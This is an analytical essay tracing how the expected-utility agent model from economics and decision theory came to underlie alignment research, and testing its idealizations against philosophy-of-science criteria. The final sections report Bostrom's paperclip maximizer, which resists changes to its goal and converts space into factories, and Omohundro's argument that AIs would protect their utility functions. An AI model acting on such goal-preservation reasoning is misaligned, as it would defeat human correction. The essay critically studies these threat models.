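# How idealized agent models became entrenched in alignment research

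## The rational agent of decision theory and economics

An agent model is a simplified description of what a decision-maker wants, what it believes and how it chooses. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has relied heavily on one such model, the expected-utility maximizer. This agent assigns a number to every possible outcome of an action, averages the numbers weighted by probability, and picks the action with the highest average, or at least chooses as if it had done so. Economists, mathematicians and philosophers developed the model to study human choice. It is an idealization, an assumption that researchers know to be false but adopt to make a model simpler or solvable. No person always chooses this way, and no computer could do so exactly in a world as complicated as the real one. Even so, many arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous describe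 the AI as an agent of this kind.

### Preferences, utilities and expected utility

Decision theory starts from preferences. An agent prefers option A to option B when it takes A to be more desirable, and is indifferent when it takes them to be equally desirable. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In modern usage these numbers measure preference, not pleasure, money or self-interest. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners has a higher utility for the charitable outcome, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out.

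Most actions have uncertain results, so the theory also needs probabilities. Write p(o|a) for the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and u(o) for the utility of that outcome. The expected utility of the action is then

EU(a) = Σ p(o|a) u(o)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The rule is to take the action for which this sum is highest.

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it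 is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. Choice under uncertainty therefore depends on how far apart the outcomes are in utility, as well as on their ranking.

The standard way to measure such distances is with a lottery, an option that yields various outcomes with stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller chooses between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery that leads to Cardiff if it succeeds and to Amsterdam if it fails, and the chance of success is varied until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up a scale that runs from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4; with the ends at 1 and 5, it gets 4. The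 zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. For the same reason, the utilities of two agents are not comparable. Two travellers with identical preferences may get identical utilities even though one would love to visit Cardiff and the other dislikes all three cities but Cardiff least.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The holiday example takes for granted that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed when this is a legitimate way to describe someone. Their theorem rests on four conditions, or axioms, which concern only an agent's preferences among lotteries:

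- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, this does not change when both A and B become part of a larger lottery with the same chance of some third prize C.
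- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

None of the axioms is beyond dispute. Continuity implies that a person would accept some sufficiently small chance of death in return for ten dollars. Many people say they would not, although they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. Independence looks compelling in the abstract, yet people often violate it in experiments. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that left it with what it had at the start.

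The plausibility of completeness depends on what "preference" means more than that of any other axiom does. If a preference is just a choice, completeness holds almost automatically, since an agent that faces two options has to end up with one of them. But if a preference is a judgment about which option is better, an agent may not have one. For example, someone may have no view on whether it is better that two more people in the world learn to read or that two more people live to sixty, and many philosophers hold that rationality does not require one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists require only that a person could fill in the missing preferences without violating the other axioms.

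Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given, as they are at a roulette table. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit has no given odds and must rely on personal judgment about the weather. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach to such cases by deriving both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's preferences. His theory makes the very demanding assumption that the agent ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including assignments that no action could produce. One such "act" results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Another produces total bliss for everyone even in the state where a meteor has wiped out humanity.

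Both results are representation theorems. They establish when an outside observer can describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, but not whether anything inside the agent computes one. The traveller who is indifferent at a chance of 3/4 need never have thought of a number. Another encyclopedia entry titled *Decision Theory* likewise treats expected utility as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure that rational people must follow. Rational people "merely act as if" they maximize it, so the utility function is called an as-if representation of their preferences.

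The gap between description and mechanism matters because, as several philosophers have observed, an agent that fits the expected-utility description also fits others. In these, its degrees of belief break the laws of probability and it does not maximize expected utility. One way to justify preferring the expected-utility description is to stipulate that having a utility function just means having the right pattern of preferences. This closes the gap by definition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of this move still have to show that the description explains anything, and that it explains more than its rivals do. The theorem also permits a utility function that ranks outcomes by any feature, so we cannot tell from the fact that an agent satisfies the axioms whether it wants wealth, safety or leisure.

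### Homo economicus

Economists call a person who follows this theory exactly homo economicus, or economic man. The idea is older than the theorem, and John Stuart Mill described it in an 1836 essay later included in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*. Mill asked what people would do if the desire for wealth ruled all their actions, checked only by their dislike of labour and their wish to enjoy costly pleasures now. He added that no economist had ever been "so absurd as to suppose that mankind are really thus constituted". He wanted to study one cause at a time, much as astronomers had to know the separate laws of two forces before they could explain how the planets move.

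Mill held that economists should use the assumption only for those parts of life in which people openly pursue wealth as their main aim, and should correct the result for other motives before applying it to a real case. He never used the phrase "economic man", which commentators on his method brought into circulation in the 1870s, some of them to attack it. In the following decades economists replaced the seeker of wealth with a maximizer of utility in general, and after 1944 the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gave them an exact description of such a person's preferences under risk.

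Philosophers today mostly treat the theory as normative, a standard for how people ought to choose. Economists have often treated it as a description of how people do choose, or as a tool that predicts their choices even if it gets the psychology wrong. The theory's failures as a description of people therefore don't refute it as a standard, but neither does its appeal as a standard show that it predicts behaviour. An argument about what a future AI system will do must use the theory to predict behaviour.

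### The rational agent in artificial intelligence

Computer scientists also took the rational agent as something to build. Michael Wellman, in *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that AI researchers were increasingly adopting the premises of economics, including the premise that it is useful to model behaviour "in terms of a rationality abstraction". After two decades of such work, David Parkes and Wellman (2015) wrote in a *Science* review, *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, that AI researchers "aim to construct a synthetic homo economicus", which they called the mythical perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics. They named the new species machina economicus. In an interview with Harvard's engineering school, Parkes attributed the affinity between AI and economics to a shared language of "utility, probability, and reasoning about others".

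Students of AI meet the same agent in the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The economist Naudé (2023) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* that the textbook defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts, the inputs from their environment, and perform actions. Each agent implements a function from the sequence of percepts so far to an action. This definition alone covers a thermostat as well as a chess program. A rational agent must also select the action that it can expect to score highest on some measure of performance, given its percepts and what it already knows. This is expected-utility maximization with the score in place of utility.

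Naudé lists several counterparts of the utility function in AI practice, including the reward functions of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a numerical score) and the loss functions that programmers minimize when they train a network to classify images. A loss function is a utility function with the sign reversed. This close parallel holds for the training process but does not automatically extend to the trained system. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) warns that an agent trained on a given reward function often does not pursue that reward as its own goal, especially when the setting changes after training.

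The purest version of the rational agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Hutter held that every task that requires intelligence can be expressed as maximizing some expected utility, and AIXI is the agent that would do this with unlimited computation. At each step, it considers all the computer programs that could have produced its observations so far, given its past actions. Each program is a hypothesis about what world the agent is in, and a program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses count for more. AIXI then compares all the strategies it could follow up to some horizon, calculates each one's average total reward across the weighted programs, and takes the first action of the best strategy. In the formula above, u is total reward and p comes from a weighted mixture of all computable worlds.

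No machine can run AIXI, because finding the programs that fit its observations would require knowing what each program eventually outputs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine even whether a program will ever stop. Much simpler versions of the ideal can also require impractical amounts of computation. An agent with ten possible actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ action sequences to compare, even if it ignores uncertainty about the world. Levine calls the assumption of unbounded computation a serious drawback of the classical picture.

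Economists had long known of the difficulty. In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed replacing the all-knowing agent with one of limited knowledge and ability, and a literature on bounded rationality grew from his proposal. Naudé describes one formal version, in which the agent has a default strategy and a budget. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The agent may improve on its default strategy as long as the divergence between the new strategy and the default does not exceed the budget.

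Theoretical neuroscientists model the agent as an active predictor. Instead of a utility function, this agent has a goal distribution, which gives each observation a probability reflecting how much the agent would like to receive it. The agent acts to avoid surprise, meaning observations that are improbable under this distribution. Levine's example is an animal that expects, in this sense, to be at 37°C. A chill counts as a surprise, which the animal removes by dressing more warmly. Levine shows that if the utility of an observation is the logarithm of its goal probability, part of the predictor's rule is expected-utility maximization. The rest is a direct preference for informative observations, which the classical agent values only as a means to other things. This preference lets the predictor do without some of the planning the classical agent needs. The classical model was therefore never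 the only option, though its best-developed rival shares much of its mathematics.

### A model for systems that do not yet exist

Alignment researchers try to ensure that AI systems do what they are supposed to do and cause no harm. They can run experiments on existing systems, but part of their work concerns systems more capable than any now in operation. Nobody can yet test whether a safeguard would hold against such a system, and waiting until one exists is dangerous if the failure would be irreversible. Researchers therefore need a model to predict how it would behave. The expected-utility maximizer is an obvious candidate because it requires no knowledge of how engineers will build the system, and researchers can calculate the behaviour once they specify the utility function and the beliefs. The model may also fit machines better than people, since engineers train AI systems on explicit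 numerical objectives and, if Parkes and Wellman are right, have been trying to build just such an agent.

The model does not by itself imply an alarming conclusion. Naudé started from the same theory and argued in 2023 that it confines AI systems to narrow applications, or "small worlds", where alignment is a somewhat less urgent worry. That argument has since become less convincing. Levine reports that in 2019, AI systems succeeded about half the time on tasks from a software suite that would take a skilled person seconds, and that by May 2026 they succeeded at the same rate on tasks that would take about sixteen hours. Still, the disagreement shows how much depends on the assumptions a writer adds to the theory about the utility function, the breadth of the agent's world, and whether the agent really computes anything or only appears to from outside.

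Mill could state which conclusions rested on his economic man and how to correct them for the motives he had left out. It is harder to identify which conclusions about advanced AI would fail if the system were not an expected-utility maximizer, and to correct them. A further question is how those conclusions came to depend on an idealized agent that economists had introduced as a convenient fiction.

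## When a false assumption is harmless and when a conclusion depends on it

Suppose someone drops a small steel ball from a height of 10 metres, and we ignore the air. Gravity accelerates the ball at g = 9.8 metres per second per second, so the time it takes to fall a height h is

t = √(2h/g) = √(20/9.8) ≈ 1.4 seconds

The formula is very nearly right for a ball two centimetres across, because air resistance adds less than a hundredth of a second to the fall. But a feather drifting down at about one metre per second takes around ten seconds, about seven times as long as the formula predicts. The assumption that there is no air is equally false in both cases.

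Even for a steel ball, a formula that ignores air resistance can be wrong. If the ball falls from an aeroplane 3,000 metres up, it soon reaches a steady speed of roughly 60 metres per second, at which air resistance balances its weight. The formula gives a fall of about 25 seconds, but the real fall takes about twice as long. Whether we can trust a conclusion drawn from a false assumption therefore depends on what the conclusion is about and how much accuracy we need. Philosophers of science and economists have developed several ways to tell when a false assumption is harmless.

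### Idealizations that scientists plan to remove

Physicists account for air resistance by adding a drag force that grows with the square of the speed. When the correction is small, the fall takes longer than the vacuum formula predicts by a fraction of about gh/(6v²), where v is the steady speed the object would eventually reach. For the ball dropped from 10 metres, this is less than half a percent. For the feather, v is so low that the correction would be larger than the original answer, which is a sign that the simple formula no longer applies. The more realistic model includes the simple one as a special case and shows where it fails.

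In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin named such simplifications Galilean idealizations, after Galileo, who studied motion by ignoring friction and air resistance. Scientists adopt them to make a problem solvable and intend to remove them later. McMullin held that this removal, called de-idealization, can also justify having used the simplified model.

Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, discuss one of McMullin's examples, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr assumed that the nucleus doesn't move and that the electron orbits it without radiating energy. He also used Newton's mechanics, although electrons in low orbits move fast enough for relativity to matter. Physicists knew from the start that none of this was strictly accurate. Yet the model gave a value for the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits, close to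 the one already measured. A few years later Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity. His version predicted small splittings in the spectral lines and reduced to Bohr's when the electron moved slowly compared with light, so Bohr's main results had not depended on leaving relativity out.

The ideal gas law is a simpler case. It relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n units of gas by PV = nRT, where R is a constant, on the assumption that molecules take up no room and exert no forces on each other. The van der Waals equation adds a correction for each of these:

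(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here *a* measures the attraction between molecules and *b* the room they take up. If both are zero, the equation reduces to the ideal gas law. The corrections hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature, so people who use the ideal gas law know when they can trust it. The van der Waals equation is also an idealization, since it treats molecules as featureless hard spheres. But it predicts, at least roughly, that a gas can condense into a liquid, which the ideal gas law does not.

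Several philosophers think de-idealization is too demanding a standard. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, question the idea that scientists could reverse their simplifications. Scientists seldom start from a full description of the world and strip it down, so they have no steps to reverse. More often they start from a simple model and add to it. Luo and Chua agree that nobody has a full description to return to, and they propose a weaker standard. Researchers can place some trust in a model when they can show that it comes close, in the respects that matter for their purpose, to something they have reason to think is more realistic. This may be a less idealized model, a model built by other methods, or a measurement. Sommerfeld's atom meets the standard even though its proton had no internal structure. Luo and Chua illustrate the role of purpose with a stick figure, which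 is close enough to a person for studying how arms and legs swing in walking but useless for studying facial expressions.

The strict method, which corrects one assumption at a time as the van der Waals equation does, is not always available, and this is one reason to accept a weaker standard. In some models, the false assumptions are so interlocked that nobody can replace one and leave the rest alone. Rice (2018) calls these holistic distortions in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. They prevent us from applying a common test, also described by Rice, that counts an idealization as harmless if replacing it with the truth would barely change the model's predictions. In other cases, a parameter can be varied, but the model does not change smoothly with it. Luo and Chua's example is a universe with a cosmological constant, a term in Einstein's equations that makes empty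 space curve. As the constant shrinks to zero, the universe's energy jumps, so the universe does not approach flat space smoothly as one would expect.

### Idealizations that may stay for good

Scientists do not need to remove every idealization. In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, Weisberg (2007) found little agreement among philosophers about what justifies idealization. He contrasted Galilean idealization, in which scientists plan to remove the distortion later, with two practices in which they have no such plan.

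In minimalist idealization, a model includes only the factors that make a difference to what it explains. Someone explaining why a cannonball and a musket ball dropped together land at almost the same time can leave out the air permanently, because gravity explains the result. Including the air would make the predictions more accurate but wouldn't make the explanation clearer. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several models whose simplifications conflict, because no single model serves all their aims. A weather forecaster may use one model for a storm's path and another for its rainfall.

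Walmsley (2018) disputes this classification in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, arguing that Weisberg's minimalist category is too minimal and that the multiple-models category misdescribes ensemble modelling, in which researchers run a set of models side by side. Still, the distinction affects what critics can fairly demand of researchers who use the rational agent model. Mill's economic man was a Galilean idealization, because Mill meant to correct for other motives before applying the result. If the expected-utility maximizer plays the same role in alignment research, researchers should eventually replace it with a more realistic model. If they intend it as a minimalist model, they need not replace it, but they should provide evidence that consistent pursuit of a goal is the main driver of capable AI systems' behaviour. If it is one model among several, a conclusion that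 no other model supports deserves less confidence.

In a 2017 book, the philosopher Angela Potochnik argues that idealizations are rampant in science and unchecked, in that scientists put little effort into removing them or even controlling their influence. She says some will never go away, either because they help scientists represent the most important causes or because a model without them would be more than people and computers can handle.

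Luo and Chua reply that Potochnik has in mind a very demanding check, one that would show every omitted factor to be unimportant. Physicists make more modest checks all the time. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. An engineer can keep using the vacuum formula for steel balls forever because someone once worked out how little the air matters. Potochnik is persuasive that a permanent idealization need not be a defect, but scientists' continued use of an assumption does not show that anyone has examined it.

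### One sentence in three roles

An assumption such as "there is no air" can mean different things depending on who writes it and why. Musgrave's *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory* (1981) distinguished three roles an assumption can have.

- A negligibility assumption states that some factor has too little effect to matter. On this reading the sentence means that air makes no appreciable difference to the fall, which is true of the steel ball at 10 metres and false of the feather.
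- A domain assumption states where a theory applies. The sentence then restricts the theory to falls in a vacuum, such as on the Moon, and the theory has no bearing on a feather in a garden.
- A heuristic assumption is a step in working the theory out. A textbook author treats the case without air first because it is easier, and brings in the air in the next chapter.

To check a negligibility assumption, we measure the effect of the neglected factor or calculate it from a theory that includes the factor. To check a domain assumption, we find out whether the case that interests us lies inside the domain. A heuristic assumption is acceptable as long as later work removes it, and until then we can learn little from the result about how real objects fall.

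An assumption can move between the three roles without anyone noticing, because its wording stays the same. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem about bodies falling in a vacuum. "There is no air" marks the theorem's domain, and nobody can object to it. A second writer cites the theorem in an article about feathers, where "there is no air" has to mean that air makes a negligible difference to feathers, which nobody has measured. When a reader objects that feathers fall slowly, a third writer answers that every science must begin with simple cases, which turns the sentence into a heuristic assumption. Each step sounds reasonable, but nobody has proved anything about feathers.

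The assumption that an agent maximizes expected utility can also change meaning from one use to another. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem applies only to agents whose preferences satisfy its axioms. In a forecast about a future AI system, the assumption has to mean either that the system will satisfy the axioms or that its departures from them will be too small to affect the outcome. The theorem supports neither of these claims about machines. A course on AI safety may present the agent as a heuristic, a simple case to consider before messier ones. Each of these uses is legitimate, but evidence for one is not evidence for another.

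### Friedman's defence and its limits

Musgrave was answering the economist Milton Friedman, who had defended false assumptions in a 1953 essay with the dictum "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Friedman reasoned that a good hypothesis explains much by little, so it has to leave out nearly everything about the situations it covers and is bound to describe them inaccurately. He added that unrealistic assumptions do not guarantee a good theory. According to Musgrave, the dictum looks convincing only if we fail to separate the three roles. For example, "there is no air" in its negligibility role means only that the air's effect is too small to matter, which is true if the theory works.

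Friedman thought a theory should be judged by whether it predicts accurately enough for the purpose at hand, and better than its rivals. He also used the example of a falling body. The vacuum formula assumes zero air pressure, while the pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman thought it foolish to ask whether 15 is close to zero before asking how well the formula works for a given object. His most famous example is an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if calculating the angles with complicated formulas. Nobody believes the player does the mathematics, but a player who could not somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert. Friedman argued that firms likewise act as if they were maximizing their expected returns, because firms that fall far short of this tend to lose money and disappear.

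This defence is stricter than its reputation suggests. Friedman held that a hypothesis must state the circumstances in which it works. He expected that economists could treat cigarette makers as perfect competitors when predicting how a tax would affect prices. The same assumption would have misled them about price controls in the Second World War, when the firms largely kept to the legal prices and still produced more.

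An assumption can be judged by its predictions only if those predictions can be checked. A forecast about an AI system far more capable than any in existence can't yet be checked against the system itself. Friedman considered cases in which no satisfactory test is possible in the near future. A researcher then has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the success of the same assumption with related phenomena. The value of this evidence depends on how closely related the phenomena are, which he admitted is hard to judge. He also noticed that people with different backgrounds judge it differently. Economists, who have seen the assumption of single-minded profit-seeking work in many settings, will more readily accept an explanation of racial discrimination in hiring that relies on it than sociologists will. Friedman considered neither group's evidence conclusive.

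By this standard, the expected-utility model's record with human markets or game-playing programs gives it some support as a model of future AI. How much depends on how similar those cases are to the future system, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about. The billiard argument is also weaker when applied to such a system. We infer that the player acts as if calculating because we have watched the shots and know what the player is trying to do. With a machine nobody has built, we have to assume the skill, the goal and the behaviour.

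Friedman dismissed complaints about unrealistic assumptions unless the critic could offer a hypothesis that predicts better. When nobody can check predictions, critics cannot meet this demand and defenders cannot claim predictive success. Both sides need a test they can apply before the system exists.

### Crucial assumptions

One way to test whether a conclusion depends on an assumption is to change the assumption and see what happens to the conclusion. *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (Solow, 1956) begins by granting that "All theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true." Solow thought the skill lies in simplifying so that the final results are not very sensitive to the simplifications. He called an assumption crucial if the conclusions do depend on it sensitively. He held that crucial assumptions ought to be reasonably realistic, and that a result is doubtful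 if it comes from a crucial assumption that is doubtful. Such an assumption is load-bearing, meaning that without it the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

Solow applied the idea to an alarming result in the growth model of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar. In that model, the capital stock can grow steadily only at the rate s/a, where s is the share of income that people save and a is the amount of capital needed to produce one unit of output. If people save 12 percent of income and a is 4, this rate is 3 percent a year. If the labour force grows faster than that, unemployment rises without limit, and if it grows more slowly, more and more capital stands idle. Steady growth with full employment therefore requires capital and the labour force to grow at exactly the same rate.

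Solow kept all the assumptions of this model except one. Harrod and Domar had supposed that production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions. Solow let firms substitute one for the other. Write r for the amount of capital per worker, F(r,1) for output per worker and n for the growth rate of the labour force. Then

dr/dt = sF(r,1) − nr

In the standard case, capital per worker (r) rises when it is low, because savings add capital faster than the workforce grows, and falls when it is high. The economy therefore moves towards steady growth from almost any starting point, and the knife-edge instability disappears. Solow also showed that this outcome is not inevitable, since other relations between inputs and output can produce several steady growth paths or none. But he had shown that the knife-edge result came from assuming that capital and labor are used in fixed proportions, which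 few economists would have defended as a description of the long run.

Hansen (2016) noticed that the economist Dani Rodrik had a very similar idea. Rodrik calls an assumption critical if making it more realistic would substantively change the conclusion. The change must be towards the truth because almost any theory fails under some change to its assumptions, and only a more realistic one tests whether the conclusion depends on the falsehood. Hansen also cited a footnote in which Solow pointed out that the same assumption can be crucial for one question and trivial for another. Transport costs were a minor complication in David Ricardo's theory of trade but vital to Johann von Thünen's study of how farming changes with distance from a town.

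### Robustness analysis

Robustness analysis extends this from one assumption to many. Researchers check whether several models that make different simplifications give the same result. If they do, the result probably does not depend on any one of the simplifications. The biologist Richard Levins, who recommended the method in 1966, summed it up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

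Luo and Chua give an example from the study of black holes, where the earliest models assumed perfect symmetry because physicists could not otherwise solve Einstein's equations. These models contained singularities, places where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite, and many long suspected that the symmetry produced them. From 1965, Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved that singularities occur without assuming symmetry. They assumed only some general conditions, such as that energy density is never negative, and that gravity has become strong enough somewhere to trap light.

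The theorems changed the result as well as the assumptions. The old result was about infinite curvature, but in the theorems a singularity is a path through space and time that ends and cannot be continued, which is a different mathematical object. Luo and Chua think the two are close enough in meaning for the old result to count as confirmed, though they allow that this may depend on the problem. When an argument still works without an assumption, we therefore have to check that its conclusion is still the same.

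A more serious weakness is that models can give the same result because they share a false assumption. If ten physicists calculate the fall of a feather with ten values for the strength of gravity, and all of them leave out the air, they will all conclude that feathers fall fast. Their agreement shows that the conclusion does not depend on which of those values they used, but not whether it depends on leaving out the air. Similarly, if expected-utility maximizers with many different utility functions all turned out to seek power, this would show that the conclusion does not depend on a particular utility function. Finding out whether it also holds for systems that are not expected-utility maximizers would require varying the kind of agent.

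### How an assumption becomes entrenched

Friedman thought that if economists had used a hypothesis for a long time and nobody had developed a coherent alternative that others accepted, this was strong indirect evidence of its worth. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt offers another explanation of why things last.

Wimsatt developed the idea of generative entrenchment in the 1980s by thinking about embryos. A feature is more entrenched the more other things depend on it. Many later steps in an embryo's development depend on the early ones, so a mutation that alters an early step is likely to disrupt everything that follows from it and kill the organism, whereas a change to a late step may alter only a detail. Evolution therefore tends to preserve the early steps, whether or not they are the best possible design.

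Wimsatt extended this to technology, culture and scientific theories. Researchers who adopt an assumption define terms with it, prove theorems from it and train students to use it. Anyone who later replaces the assumption has to rebuild or abandon much of that work. An assumption can become entrenched in this way even if every researcher knows it is false, because each may still find it sensible to keep it for the next paper.

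If each use could have shown the assumption failing, as when engineers rely on the ideal gas law to design equipment that then works, its survival is good evidence for it. If people mostly used it to derive further results, without checking them against observation, it may have survived only because replacing it was difficult. Friedman's argument works only in the first case, so how long an assumption has lasted means little until we know how people used it.

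An assumption can be entrenched even though no conclusion depends on it. Because of Benjamin Franklin's choice of which electric charge to call positive, physicists describe current as flowing from positive to negative, although the electrons in a metal wire move the other way. Textbooks, circuit diagrams and equations all follow this convention, so changing it would take a great deal of work. But it does no harm, because no prediction about a circuit depends on it. Conversely, an assumption in a paper published yesterday may be essential to the paper's conclusion and still be easy to drop. The most concerning assumptions are both entrenched and essential to a conclusion, because researchers have a standing reason not to revise them.

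### Four questions for an idealized model

The following questions can be put to any argument that starts from an idealized agent.

1. What role does the assumption play? Whoever makes the argument should be able to say whether departures from the assumption are negligible, whether the conclusion covers only cases where the assumption holds, or whether a later step will drop it. If a theorem uses it in one role and a forecast in another, the theorem alone does not support the forecast.
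2. Does the conclusion survive its removal? To find out, we make the assumption more realistic, leave the others in place, and derive the conclusion again. If this fails, the assumption is load-bearing in that argument and needs evidence of its own. The conclusion may still be true for other reasons.
3. Is there a known path to a more realistic model? The gas law has the van der Waals equation. For the rational agent, the work on bounded rationality that followed Herbert Simon's proposal is one candidate. A partial path is enough, provided it shows how the conclusions change along the way.
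4. What observation would show the model out of its range? With the feather, a stopwatch is enough. With an AI system, someone has to name in advance a behaviour that the model rules out. This is harder than it sounds, because a utility function can rank outcomes by any feature at all, and almost any single action will therefore maximize some utility function or other.

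## From economic model to forecast of machine behaviour, 2003 to 2014

### Paperclips as a possible goal

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked readers to imagine a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Superintelligent here means far outperforming the best human minds in practically every field. Paperclips have since become the standard illustration of what could go wrong with advanced AI, but Bostrom mentioned them only twice in the paper, making a different point each time.

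Bostrom first mentioned paperclips to warn readers not to expect human motives in machines. He thought a superintelligence might have serving humanity as its highest goal and feel no urge to rebel, or might care only about paperclips and resist any attempt to change that. He did not say how likely either was. An online encyclopedia entry, *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), explains that paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the goal, unlike curing cancer, carries little emotional weight. Pointing out that no company would want one is therefore not an objection to the example.

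Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the superintelligence turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. For this to happen, it must be possible for the machine to have a strange goal, that goal must be its only one and have no upper limit, and the machine must be too powerful for anyone to stop.

Bostrom stated one of the conditions himself. He argued that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would stay friendly, since an agent that wants X will not turn itself into one that wants Y if this makes X less likely. This reasoning need not apply to people, who have competing drives and may have no top goal at all. It applies to a superintelligence if the machine has "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal". In Musgrave's terms this is a domain assumption,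 because it marks out the machines that the argument covers. Bostrom considered the argument a good reason to build superintelligence with such a goal structure, so he was recommending the single-minded agent as a safe design. He did not cite a utility function or a theorem to show that machines would become single-minded on their own.

### Omohundro's argument from self-improvement

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made that broader claim four years later, at a conference in San Francisco in September 2007. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on software that could understand and rewrite itself. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, he said that economists had already supplied the theory needed to predict what such software would do, even after many rounds of rewriting. He granted that homo economicus is a poor model of people and found the name ironic, but he expected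 classical economic theory to be "a much better description of AI's than it is of people".

Omohundro told his audience that it is hard to argue that an AI system that evolved in some complicated way must obey a particular set of axioms. He therefore argued that a system that violates the axioms will waste resources. Anything a system does uses space, time, matter or free energy (energy that can do work). Omohundro called it a vulnerability when a system uses up these resources with no benefit by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off.

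Evolution removes a species' weaknesses only if they cause trouble in the environment where it lives. Omohundro recalled a bird that saw its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car, took it for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back every day for a month. If birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, those that ignored them would have left more offspring. Omohundro thought this also explained why people reason well about familiar situations and badly about others. A self-improving machine could look for weaknesses that had never harmed it and remove them in advance. He concluded that machines built from neural networks, evolutionary algorithms or theorem provers would all converge on the rational agent of economics.

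Omohundro offered a serious reason to expect the theory to succeed for machines even if it fails for humans, the most intelligent creatures we know. His argument assumes that a machine can recognize its own inconsistencies, can change itself without causing worse faults, and will find the change worth making. Suppose a delivery robot has a circular preference that wastes one unit of energy a year, and finding and removing the fault would take fifty units. If the robot expects to run for ten years, it does better to leave the fault alone. An agent that economizes on resources will therefore tolerate some inconsistencies, for the same economic reasons that lead it to remove others.

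Omohundro also told his audience about a theorem that any agent without vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent. Philosophers dispute whether the theorems he had in mind prove this. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales lists Omohundro's 2007 and 2008 papers among the inspirations for the argument that advanced AI will behave as if it maximized expected utility.

### From a design for software to a prediction about all AI

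In October 2007 Omohundro, in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, started from a practical problem. Software was unreliable: a European rocket worth $500 million had exploded because of an error in converting a number. He proposed that machines should write software instead of people, and introduced the rational agent as a way for them to make the many small decisions involved. Suppose two programs share a fixed amount of space S. If the first gets s, their running times are T₁(s) and T₂(S − s). In the usual case, where each extra bit of space helps less than the one before, the total time is lowest when

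T₁′(s) = T₂′(S − s)

The system should divide space between the two programs so that a little more would speed up either one by the same amount. If one program would gain more than the other, the system should move space to that program. Omohundro applied the same rule to processors, memory and the size of an animal's heart relative to its lungs.

The rational agent here is a specification that an engineer may or may not adopt, and Omohundro said that no self-improving systems of the kind he had in mind existed yet. Near the end of the talk he moved from advising programmers to predicting how machines would behave even if their programmers had never heard the advice. He defined an AI as a system that has goals and acts to make them more likely to come about. He argued that any AI would want to improve itself, because doing so would make all its later actions more effective. Self-improving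 AIs would want to be rational, because otherwise they would lose resources for nothing. A rational agent would also protect its utility function, since a later version with a different one would do things that the present version rates poorly.

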